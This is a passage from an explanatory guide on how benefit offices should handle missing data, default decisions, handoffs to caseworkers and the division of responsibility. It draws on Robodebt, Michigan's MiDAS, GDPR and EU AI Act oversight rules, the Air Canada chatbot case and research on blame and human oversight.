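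The office should tell the claimant that the payment is provisional and what will happen if no evidence arrives by the review date. The simplest rule is that the payment then stands. Without such a rule, the payment can become a debt years later, when the payslips are no longer available.

### Robodebt: a yearly average in place of a fortnight's income

Some proxies work well, such as using February's pay to estimate March's for someone on a salary. The office can test a proxy on claims where it has both the proxy and the actual figure, by counting how often the proxy leads to the right decision. The test has to use people like those whose figures are missing, since a proxy that works for salaried employees may fail for self-employed plumbers.

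Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, used a proxy that would have failed this test. Benefits depended on each fortnight's income, but the tax office held yearly totals. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the process:

1. The software took a person's pay for the year from tax records.
2. It spread the total evenly over the year's fortnights.
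3. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported. If they didn't, it demanded repayment.

A hypothetical student earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then stops work, claims a student payment and truthfully reports no income. Her total for the tax year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Averaging makes each of her 13 true reports look A$1,000 short. Deanna Amato, whose court case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, told the Royal Commission that investigated it about a debt much like this.

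The recipient had already reported the fortnightly figure, so it wasn't missing. The department replaced it with a number that contained less information about the fortnight. A mismatch with the tax records could have been a fair reason to query the reported figure, but it couldn't show what the correct figure was.

Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed the department's data for the Royal Commission and summarised the results in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation. Among recipients with earnings, the share whose income was stable over the year ranged from under 3% on youth payments to 5–10% on parenting payments. Of those whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight.

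In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion at least, against about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The error rate is harder to state. By the end of March 2017 the department had reduced 19,980 debts, according to a minister's answer reported in HuffPost's *Centrelink sent out 20,000 false robodebts in just a few months*. Of these, 7,456 fell to zero and 12,524 fell in part, according to the Guardian's *Centrelink scandal* (2017). Commonwealth Ombudsman Manthorpe's report, *Centrelink’s Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System* (2019), found that the share of debts reduced or cancelled after the person got in touch averaged about 16% before April 2017 and 8% afterwards. The 8% was similar to the rate in the department's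 other debt programmes.

These counts include only the mistakes that somebody proved. If a person never opened the letter or couldn't find a payslip from 2011, their debt counts as correct. Victoria Legal Aid argued at the time that the true error rate was probably well above the commonly cited 20%. The share of debts that were legally invalid was far higher still, because in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) the Federal Court of Australia declared that a debt decision was not valid if it rested solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person earned at a constant rate. Nobody has established what all these people owed.

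According to Computerworld's *Ombudsman*, the Ombudsman's office concluded in 2017 that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available" to the department. But a debt calculated correctly from a yearly average can still be wrong. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, though about legal advice, not the arithmetic.

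Computerworld also reported that the scheme saved work mainly by making individuals supply the information, so that the department didn't have to request it from employers. The saving did not last, because the government cancelled the debts, promised to repay what it had collected, and then faced compensation claims. A 2021 settlement came to about A$112 million, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. Justice Beach wrote that there are many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt.

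### When the fact was never recorded

An older Australian practice shows one way to handle a value that no longer exists anywhere. Matthew Chaplin received youth allowance in 2014–15 while working casually at a grocery store. His weekly payslips gave only his total hours, so when a payslip covered parts of two benefit fortnights, it didn't show how much he had earned in each. From the early 1990s to 2020, the benefits department used "income apportionment" in such cases, spreading the pay across the days it covered.

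In June 2026 the High Court of Australia dismissed Chaplin's appeal in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026). According to Australasian Lawyer's *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case* (2026), when an official can't determine the fortnight in which someone earned income, it counts in the fortnight in which the official is satisfied that they received it. The date of receipt is also a substitute for the missing fact, but it is better than an average because a bank statement can prove it and the rule is the same for everybody. The objection is that the state may now recover debts from people whose records were lost or never made.

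The Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision* puts the median affected debt at A$330 and the average age of the debts at 19 years. Much of the evidence has been lost over that time. In an internal review published on the freedom-of-information website Right to Know, staff had enough on file to recalculate only 45 of 144 apportioned debts. The first recalculation took five hours and cut the debt from A$193.47 to A$77.41. The department is instead offering one-off payments of up to A$600 for each eligible debt, according to its *Public statement income apportionment following High Court decision* (2026). Setting a date to review each debt a few weeks after the original decision would have cost far less.

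### MiDAS: silence as proof of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system decided who qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. According to Bridge Michigan, its design let it operate without human oversight.

When employers' records and a claimant's account disagreed, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarized the claimants' allegations about what followed. The software automatically found fraud if the claimant didn't reply within ten days or gave a reply that it classed as a sign of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that claimants had stopped checking once their benefits ended. The penalty could be four times the overpayment.

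Fraud requires intent, so the missing value was what the claimant had intended, which only she knew. The default was to presume her guilty. An unanswered letter is weak evidence about someone's income and even weaker evidence about whether they meant to lie.

Metro Times reports that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, a figure from the state's review of 22,427 findings that the software made alone. The state later reported that about 44% of the findings involving staff were also wrong, so staff involvement seems to have helped, but not nearly enough. Bridge Michigan reports that the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims, many of whom had to pay the money back. The state settled a class action for $20 million in 2022.

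People also had trouble correcting the findings. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the state auditor told the agency to explain better why it was accusing people. A claimant who doesn't know which week or employer is in question can't send the payslip that would clear her.

### Paying first and checking afterwards

Presumptive eligibility reverses this default. Under US rules in force since 2014, a participating hospital can give a patient temporary Medicaid coverage based on the patient's own account of income and household. The coverage lasts until the state decides a full application or, if the patient doesn't file one, until the last day of the month after the hospital grants it. If the patient proves ineligible, neither patient nor hospital has to pay back the cost of care during that period. States can set accuracy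 standards for hospitals and exclude those that miss them.

Under this scheme, Medicaid pays for some care that it shouldn't, somebody has to assess each patient twice, and people who never file the full application lose their coverage after a few weeks. But the coverage has an end date, which limits the loss on any one patient.

Michigan's unemployment agency, which had run MiDAS, chose to pay claims quickly when the pandemic closed businesses in 2020. WKAR's *Auditor General’s report finds UIA overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims* (2021) reports that the agency's leaders had presented the governor's office with a trade-off between fast payment and the risk of overpayment that April. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan doled out $3.9 billion improper unemployment payments, audit says* compares the $3.9 billion with the $39 billion paid to 3.5 million residents, and reports that the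 state probably won't recover most of the improper payments. The consultancy Deloitte separately estimated likely fraud alone at about $8.5 billion.

A tenth of the money is a large loss, but paying by default may still have been reasonable. Using the hardship office's costs, it is the better choice as long as more than 37.5% of claimants are eligible. The agency's worse mistake was not deciding in advance who would bear the cost of errors. It told hundreds of thousands of people to repay money they had already spent. Metro Times reports that by 2022 the agency had waived $555 million on 76,000 state claims, or about $7,300 each, and had persuaded the federal government to suspend collection from nearly 400,000 people.

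### Choosing the default

An office has to consider how serious each kind of error would be, who would bear the consequences, and who could correct it.

| Scheme | Result if the value never arrived | Who bore a wrong result | Who had to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | A debt | The recipient | The recipient, with payslips from as far back as 2010 |
| MiDAS | A finding of fraud | The claimant | The claimant, often without knowing the reason |
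| Presumptive eligibility | Cover for a few weeks | Medicaid | The state, when it decides the full application |
| Michigan's pandemic payments | Payment | The public, then claimants told to repay | The agency |

An error should fall on a party that can bear it and has the means and a reason to find it. A benefit office meets these conditions for wrong payments, because it loses money on them, has access to payroll data, and employs people to look. It has much less reason to look for wrong refusals, which save it money. The claimant has a strong reason to look for those, but she may not know that the decision was wrong or how to challenge it. Manthorpe reports that the Australian department wrote to 114,653 people to tell them they could ask for a review of their debt. Only 4,857 got in touch, and 707 asked for a review, or 0.6% of those who were sent the letter. An office that refuses by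 default and relies on appeals to correct its mistakes will hear about very few of them.

The main argument against a generous default is that people will learn to exploit it. If the hardship office pays everyone whose income is missing, some people with too much income will leave the box blank. Of its 120 incomplete claims, 84 are eligible. If all 104 ineligible claimants whose income is now on file hid it, 84 out of 224 would be eligible, or 37.5%. Paying would then be no better than refusing, and wrong payments would rise from £10,800 a week to £42,000. The office can limit this by paying each person on this basis only once, requiring a signed statement of income, and checking a random sample afterwards. It should also recalculate the share who are eligible every few months.

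A wrong "yes" can harm people who had no part in the decision. In the United States, a licensed dealer may sell a gun if the federal background check is still unfinished after three business days. Dylann Roof bought a pistol this way in April 2015 and killed nine people in a Charleston church that June. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said that a complete check would have stopped the sale. This default benefits the buyer, but a wrong sale can do strangers irreversible harm, so it would be safer to refuse the sale until the record arrives.

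The office should suspend any default while somebody is disputing it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that, unless the law expressly allows otherwise, the agency should not start or continue to recover a debt that is under review or in dispute.

### Estimating what nobody can measure

Staff may do better than the default by estimating the value from what is in the file, but different people's estimates vary more than most managers expect. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an audit at an insurance company in which several professionals separately judged the same realistic cases. For each pair of people, the auditors divided the difference between their figures by the average of the two. Executives had expected a typical difference of about 10%. The median was 55% for underwriters, who set premiums, and 43% for adjusters,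 who estimate the cost of claims.

If two caseworkers' estimates of a plumber's March income differed by 43% of their average, one might be £800 and the other £1,240. With a limit of £1,000, the result would depend on which caseworker handled the case. The audit measured only disagreement, since nobody knows the correct premium for an invented case, and people can agree on a wrong figure.

Caseworkers should write down their estimates before they discuss the claim. If a senior colleague says "about £900" first, the others tend to move towards that figure, and their agreement then adds no evidence. Once everyone has written an estimate, the caseworkers can compare reasons, which may reveal an invoice that one of them missed, and revise their figures privately before the office averages them.

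Caseworkers should also give ranges. For example, each could give three figures for the income, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance respectively that the true income is lower.

| | 5% | 50% | 95% | Chance that income is under £1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker A | £600 | £850 | £1,300 | 65% |
| Caseworker B | £700 | £1,050 | £1,500 | 44% |

The last column assumes that the probability is spread evenly between neighbouring figures. For A, £1,000 is a third of the way from £850 to £1,300, so the chance is 50% plus a third of 45%, or 65%. The office should pay even on B's estimates, because her 44% is above the 37.5% threshold. An office that asked only for her best guess would refuse the plumber, because her middle estimate is over the limit.

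Some people's ranges deserve more trust than others'. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a way to measure this and set it out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Each expert also answers test questions whose answers the organizers know. The hardship office could use old claims for which the payslip turned up later. If a caseworker's ranges are sound, the true figure should fall below her lowest figure 5% of the time, in each of the two middle bands 45% of the time, and above her highest figure 5% of the time. Her calibration score is:

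Score = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ ÷ *p*ᵢ))

Here *N* is the number of test questions, *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that should fall in band *i*, *s*ᵢ is the share that did, and χ²₃ is the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An empty band adds nothing to the sum. The score is roughly the probability that someone with sound ranges would do at least this badly by chance. With ten test claims, a caseworker whose true figures fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 in the four bands scores 0.83. A caseworker whose ranges are too narrow, so that the true figures fall 3, 2, 2 and 3, scores 0.002.

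Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so that experts can't earn a high weight by always giving a very wide range, such as "between nothing and £10,000". The result is the expert's weight in the average, but experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Abigail Colson and Cooke reported in 2018 that 227 of 320 experts in 33 studies scored below 0.05, a common cut-off. Researchers disagree about whether the weights beat a simple average. Robert Clemen argued in 2008 that the advantage was doubtful on questions not used to set the weights, while Colson and Cooke's later tests mostly favoured weighting.

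A panel would cost more than a single £300 claim is worth. It suits figures that affect thousands of claims, such as the share of silent claimants who are eligible or the cost of a wrong refusal. For one plumber's claim, two caseworkers can estimate a range, and they need to do so only when the default is a close call.

### Recording a judgment as a judgment

The status code "Estimated" warns later readers that the income is a judgment, but they also need to know how staff reached it. The office should add an entry such as this one:

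> Take-home pay for March 2026 is not known. Two caseworkers separately estimated the chance that it was under £1,000, using a February bank statement and two invoices. Their estimates were 65% and 44% (average 54%). The decision is to pay £300 provisionally and review it on 29 May. If there is no new evidence by then, the payment stands. The estimate is for use in this claim only.

The entry should also name the caseworkers, so that a reviewer can ask them about it.

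## Who is responsible after a handoff

A caseworker's name on a decision makes her easy to find if the decision turns out to be wrong, but it doesn't show that she caused the mistake. Suppose the hardship office refuses a claimant who earned £900 in March, when the limit was £1,000. Any of these people could have caused it:

- The person who supplied the fact: a caseworker phoned the employer, heard "£900" and typed £1,900.
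- The designer who framed the question: the form asked "Was her income under £1,000?", and a caseworker who had found no payslip answered "No".
- The manager who set the staffing: two posts were empty, so the caseworker had five minutes for a file that needed forty.
- The person who decided: the caseworker had the evidence, the time and the authority, and misjudged the claim.

"Responsibility" can mean a duty to do the work, a duty to put a mistake right, legal liability, or blame. A handoff can move each of these to a different person.

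### An owner for each stage

The hardship office can settle much of this in advance by naming an owner for every stage.

| Stage | Owner | What the owner answers for | What the owner doesn't answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of required inputs | Policy manager | A fact missing from the list | A listed blank that the software ignores |
| Checks and record searches | Software manager | A £0 written into a blank; the wrong person's payslip | An employer's false report |
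| Letter or question | Service designer | Unclear wording; a deadline before payday | A claimant's choice not to reply |
| Supplying the figure | Whoever reports it | An honest answer, with its source | How the office uses it |
| Deferral rule | Head of the service | The costs in the formula; claims that staff never see | One caseworker's misjudgment |
| Staff review | Caseworker | Reading the file and giving reasons | Evidence or time she didn't have |
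| Staffing and time-outs | Operations manager | Rushed reviews; claims stuck in the queue | The content of a properly staffed decision |
| Default and later review | Senior official who approved it | Who bears the loss; whether the review takes place | A false document that nobody could have detected |

One person may hold several of these roles in a small office, but each stage needs one named person who is responsible for it. The office also has to decide when responsibility for a claim passes to the caseworker. If it passes as soon as the system sends the claim, she is answerable for files she has never opened. It is fairer for the operations manager to be responsible for claims in the queue until a caseworker accepts them.

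Even with a table like this, people will tend to blame the caseworker when there is a complaint. Under the office's best rule, six claims a week go to staff, or 312 a year, and at a 10% error rate caseworkers get about 31 wrong. If the operations manager cuts the time for each review and the error rate doubles, they get about 62 wrong. The cut caused about half of those mistakes, but nobody can tell which ones. An investigator who takes the complaints one at a time will therefore attribute all 62 to caseworkers, and will see the manager's part only by comparing the error rates before and after the cut.

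### When the law counts a decision as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorizes it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Where the exception is contract or consent, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

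An organization might try to avoid Article 22 by having someone else take the final step. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A woman failed to get a loan after SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about her, and she asked the agency for her data. It gave her the score and a rough description of the method, but kept the details secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

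The CJEU, the EU's highest court, rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that the score was itself an automated decision because the lender drew "strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the lender would owe the woman an explanation it didn't have, and SCHUFA, which had the explanation, would owe her nothing.

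If an outside firm estimated each claimant's chance of being eligible, and caseworkers nearly always followed the estimate, the firm could be in SCHUFA's position. The ruling applies less directly to a score that an office produces for its own staff. The dispute then would be about whether the caseworker really took part in the decision. UK courts may take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU.

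The UK has since replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, under the Act's sixth set of commencement regulations (2026). For most automated decisions, a UK organization no longer needs one of the three exceptions, but it must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data such as health records, which hardship claims often contain.

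A decision is solely automated under the new law if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, interprets that phrase in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person should review the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to change the result. This has to happen for every decision, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. Applied to the hardship office, the draft would probably give these results:

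| What happens to the claim | Meaningful human involvement? |
|---|---|
| A caseworker phones the employer and enters £900, and the system decides | No, because she only supplies data |
| A caseworker sees "probably ineligible", glances at the file and clicks "refuse" | No, because she rubber-stamps the result |
| A trained caseworker weighs the evidence and can decide either way | Yes |
| A manager checks one payment in 20 after the money has gone out | No, because the check is late and misses most claims |
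| An analyst chooses which claims go to staff | No, because this is design work |

Asking a caseworker for one fact usually takes less of her time than asking her to make the whole decision, but in the UK the decision still counts as automated. The office may work this way, but it then needs a second group of staff, or at least a second procedure, for claimants who want a person to look at the result.

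Some simple rules may fall outside the law. The ICO gives the example of a shop that accepts only certain payment cards, where a person made the decision and the machine only applies it. An office that pays every claim still incomplete at the deadline could make the same argument. The argument is weaker if the office pays employees because 90% of them are eligible but holds back claims from the self-employed, since it is then evaluating people by their circumstances.

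Organizations often overestimate how much their staff decide. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the regulator ICO reports on employers that use software to score job applicants. Most thought the software only supported their managers' decisions. The evidence suggested it did more, because managers read the high-scoring applications and were unlikely to look at the low-scoring ones. The ICO concludes that within the same recruitment round, a person may choose the successful candidates while the software in effect rejects the others. The same could happen in a benefit office where staff read only the claims the system marks as promising.

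All this guidance is provisional. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice.

### Oversight duties under the EU's AI Act

The GDPR makes rights depend on whether a person was involved. The EU's AI Act also regulates what that person must be able to do. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The Act wouldn't cover the hardship office, which is in the UK, but it could cover a similar office in Dublin. Software that only carries out rules written by people doesn't count as AI under the Act.

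The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when the system is involved in decisions about them.

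The provider would therefore be mainly responsible for a badly framed question, and the deployer for untrained staff. Responsibility for an overloaded caseworker is less clear. "Support" might include enough time, but neither article sets a maximum caseload or mentions queues. Both articles are also better suited to someone who checks a machine's output than to someone who receives a case because a fact is missing. A caseworker with a blank income field has nothing to override. The most useful part of Article 14 for her is the duty to explain the system's limits, since a good explanation would include why the field is blank.

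Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal effect of naming automation bias in the Act. The provider has to enable awareness of the bias but doesn't have to reduce it. An organization could probably satisfy that wording with a warning like the one Jabbour and colleagues gave their clinicians, who still missed more treatments.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists their start dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

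### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that said they couldn't apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price flights, applied within days, and didn't get a refund.

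In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that it made no difference whether a false statement came from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. It found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer, and it ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

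Moffatt had also phoned the airline on the day of the first booking. An employee quoted a fare of about C$380 per flight, and there is no evidence that they discussed late applications. If the chatbot had passed its conversation to staff along with the call, the employee could have corrected the mistake.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada weakened its own case by failing to produce the contract terms it relied on. But other organizations would probably also struggle to argue that their software is a separate party. If the hardship office's agent tells a claimant that she doesn't need to send a payslip, the office can't reasonably refuse her for not sending one.

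### The moral crumple zone

Legal liability often falls on the organization, while the public and the press look for a person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame, even if the operator had little control. This would protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

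Two of her cases involve missing readings. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only whether the system had sent the valve a signal to close. Operators took it to mean the valve had closed, and they reduced the emergency water supply. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly without a reliable airspeed reading. They stalled the plane, and it hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the handoff, killing all 228 people on board.

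The operators and pilots made mistakes, and Elish doesn't deny it. She argues that "human error" is an incomplete explanation when somebody else chose the instruments, the training and the moment of the handoff.

A 2018 crash in Arizona shows how hard the idea can be to apply. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The software hadn't identified her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking while its own system was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The NTSB criticized both her inattention and Uber's poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had a brake pedal and a clear duty to watch the road, so she wasn't merely a scapegoat, but Uber had given one person the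 dull job of watching a car that usually drove itself.

### How people divide the blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested part of Elish's idea in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a person or a machine. If only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If a person and a machine had both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

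This result may not generalize. Liu and Du (2022), in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, found the reverse. When the automation and the driver jointly caused a crash, people blamed the automation more. Lima and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with 200 people each and found that participants blamed an AI and a person about equally for the same bail decision, but assigned more of the job's continuing duties to the person.

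Other experiments tested what happens when a person rejects a machine's advice. Tobia and colleagues (2021) had a representative sample of 2,000 US adults each read one of four stories in which an AI advised a doctor to give standard or unusual care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, they did not judge the doctor less harshly for rejecting it.

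Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 US adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan.

| What the radiologist missed | Jurors against the radiologist when the AI had missed it too | Jurors against the radiologist when the AI had found it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 64% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in both columns. A caseworker who expects similar treatment has a reason to follow the system's recommendation even if she doubts it, because she will be judged less harshly for an error she shares with the system than for one she makes alone. Automation bias, usually described as a failure of attention, may be partly self-protection. This is another reason to withhold the system's guess when it contains no information beyond an average.

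These are all reactions to short invented stories, mostly about cars and medicine. None of the stories involved a missing fact, and real juries hear far more evidence.

### Whether human oversight protects anyone

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms, and he thinks such policies can do harm. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that staff keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". All assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. Green argues from experiments and field studies that people mostly can't, and that they follow bad advice, reject good advice, and misjudge the algorithm's accuracy.

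If Green is right, oversight fails to help and also gives an agency a reason to adopt a flawed system, because a person is supposed to catch the errors. It also shifts blame from those who chose the system to those who operate it. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would then have a say.

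The hardship office could make this mistake without saying anything false. Its best rule sends six of every 1,000 claims to caseworkers, so the office could say that experienced staff review its hardest cases. But those staff would never see a claim in which the system had written £0 into a blank income field.

The main reply to Green is that oversight often fails because overseers lack what they need. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act on their judgment, and the right intentions. Tiredness and overwork can weaken self-control, so staffing matters as much as training.

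A child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides some evidence for the reply. Staff there saw an algorithm's risk score for each family, and for a time a technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. The staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they didn't have to judge the score by itself.

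Michigan's experience with MiDAS supports both positions. Fraud findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often as those the software made alone, so staff probably helped, though the cases may have differed. But a person's involvement doesn't justify a process that wrongly accuses so many people of fraud.

Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Sterz and colleagues describe conditions under which oversight can work, and Green asks the agency to show that those conditions hold before it relies on oversight. An agency could accept both positions. Green's evidence also applies less strongly to missing values than to predictions. It is hard to tell by looking at a risk score that it is too high, but a caseworker who phones an employer adds a fact that the system lacked. This advantage covers only the cases that the system escalates, and Green's criticism still applies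 fully to the rest.

### Remote staff whose advice a car may reject

A remote agent wrongly told a Waymo robotaxi in Austin that a school bus had no active signals, and the car drove past the bus. Several people contributed to this. The agent was responsible for looking carefully and reporting honestly. The designers had framed the question and let the car act on a "No" immediately, and managers had set the agent's training and workload.

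Waymo says its software may use or reject what remote staff tell it. On this view, the remote agent resembles a caseworker who supplies an income figure, and the software made the decision to drive on, so the company is responsible for it. European data protection law does not apply to the bus incident in Texas, but the reasoning in the SCHUFA case suggests a way to test Waymo's claim. German banks could also disregard a credit score but almost never did. If robotaxis act on nearly every answer they receive, the staff who answer are in practice making the decision.

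No outsider can check this, because all the companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. An outsider would also need to know how often the cars reject an answer from staff, and how often those rejections are correct.

If the agent's answer determines what the car does, the agent needs a usable picture, enough time, a "can't tell" button, and a way to report dangers outside the question. If the software decides, the company can't present the agent as an independent safeguard and shouldn't blame a crash on the agent. A moral crumple zone begins with a public record like that of the Austin incident, which already includes the agent's location and one-word answer but not the picture on the screen or the available replies.

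Since 2017, Texas law has treated the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences, so a ticket for passing a school bus goes to the company. A lawsuit over an injury would be more complicated. Futurism reports that Markey has asked who is liable when people overseas influence American vehicles. A court might also find it harder to get evidence from a remote agent in the Philippines than from one in Michigan.

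The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to implement fully in 2027, deals more directly with handoffs, though to a person inside the car. When the car asks that person to take over, they get a warning period, and until it ends they generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. A robotaxi company could treat its remote staff similarly, holding an agent responsible for an answer only if the record shows that the agent had a clear picture and enough time to look at it.

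## Testing and auditing a handoff rule

The people who own each stage of the hardship office's process need figures that show whether their stage works. These are the main ones:

| Measure | How the office gets it | What a bad figure may point to |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps missed | Reviewers check a random sample of claims that the system treats as complete | A fact missing from the list; software that fills blanks |
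| Needless questions | Share of letters whose answer was already on file or couldn't change the decision | Weak searches; no quick test |
| Time to an answer | Days from question to reply | Unclear letters; too few staff |
| Share unanswered | Questions still open at the deadline, for claimants and staff separately | Old addresses; evidence people can't get; a full queue |
| Coverage | Share of claims the system decides alone | Nothing, without the error rates below |
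| System errors | Wrong decisions in a random sample of the claims it kept | Outdated records; a poor deferral rule |
| Staff errors | Wrong decisions in a sample of staff reviews | Rushed work; poor handoffs |
| Outcomes after a default | Follow-up of claims the office settled without the figure | A default that no longer suits the claimants |

The first two measures resemble the two halves of HiL-Bench's Ask-F1 score, but the office should keep them separate because a missed gap does far more harm than a needless letter. It should also count wrong payments and wrong refusals separately. It should report the share of requests left unanswered alongside the time to an answer. Otherwise, a process in which slow repliers give up looks faster than one in which they eventually reply.

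Each figure needs a breakdown by group. If the system missed gaps in four of the 40 apparently complete claims from self-employed people and in none of the 840 from employees, the overall miss rate would be under 0.5%, but the rate for self-employed people would be 10%.

### Why a low escalation rate proves nothing

Under its best rule, the office sends six of its 1,000 weekly claims to staff, so its coverage is 99.4%. Suppose a software update then makes the system write £0 into every blank income field. The system stops sending letters, escalates nothing, and reaches 100% coverage. It pays all 120 incomplete claims, 36 of them wrongly, at a loss of £10,800 a week. Under the earlier rule, searches, letters, reviews and the remaining mistakes would have cost about £1,050 a week.

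Escalations can also fall for a good reason, such as a better payroll search. The office can tell the difference by checking the source of each income figure. A better search produces more figures with a named source, while the faulty update produces zeros without one.

### Errors that nobody sees

An office learns whether it was right in only some of its decisions. If it pays a claimant, a later payroll report may show that she earned too much. If it refuses her, it has little reason to look again, and few people appeal. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decisions being tested determine which outcomes anyone observes. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would miss the hearing only if the judge releases him.

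In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes working for a company that made very small loans. When an officer approved a loan that an AI system would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right, but when the officer refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment record because no loan was made.

The resulting uncertainty can be large. Over 20 weeks, the hardship office's caseworkers see about 120 self-employed claims and refuse about 60. A manager asks what would happen if the system paid all 120. Each of the 60 extra payments would save £500 if the claimant was eligible and lose £300 if she wasn't, so the change could be anything from £30,000 better to £18,000 worse, not counting saved staff time. At the example's 10% error rate, six of the 60 are eligible and the change would lose £13,200,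 but the office can't see that in its payment records.

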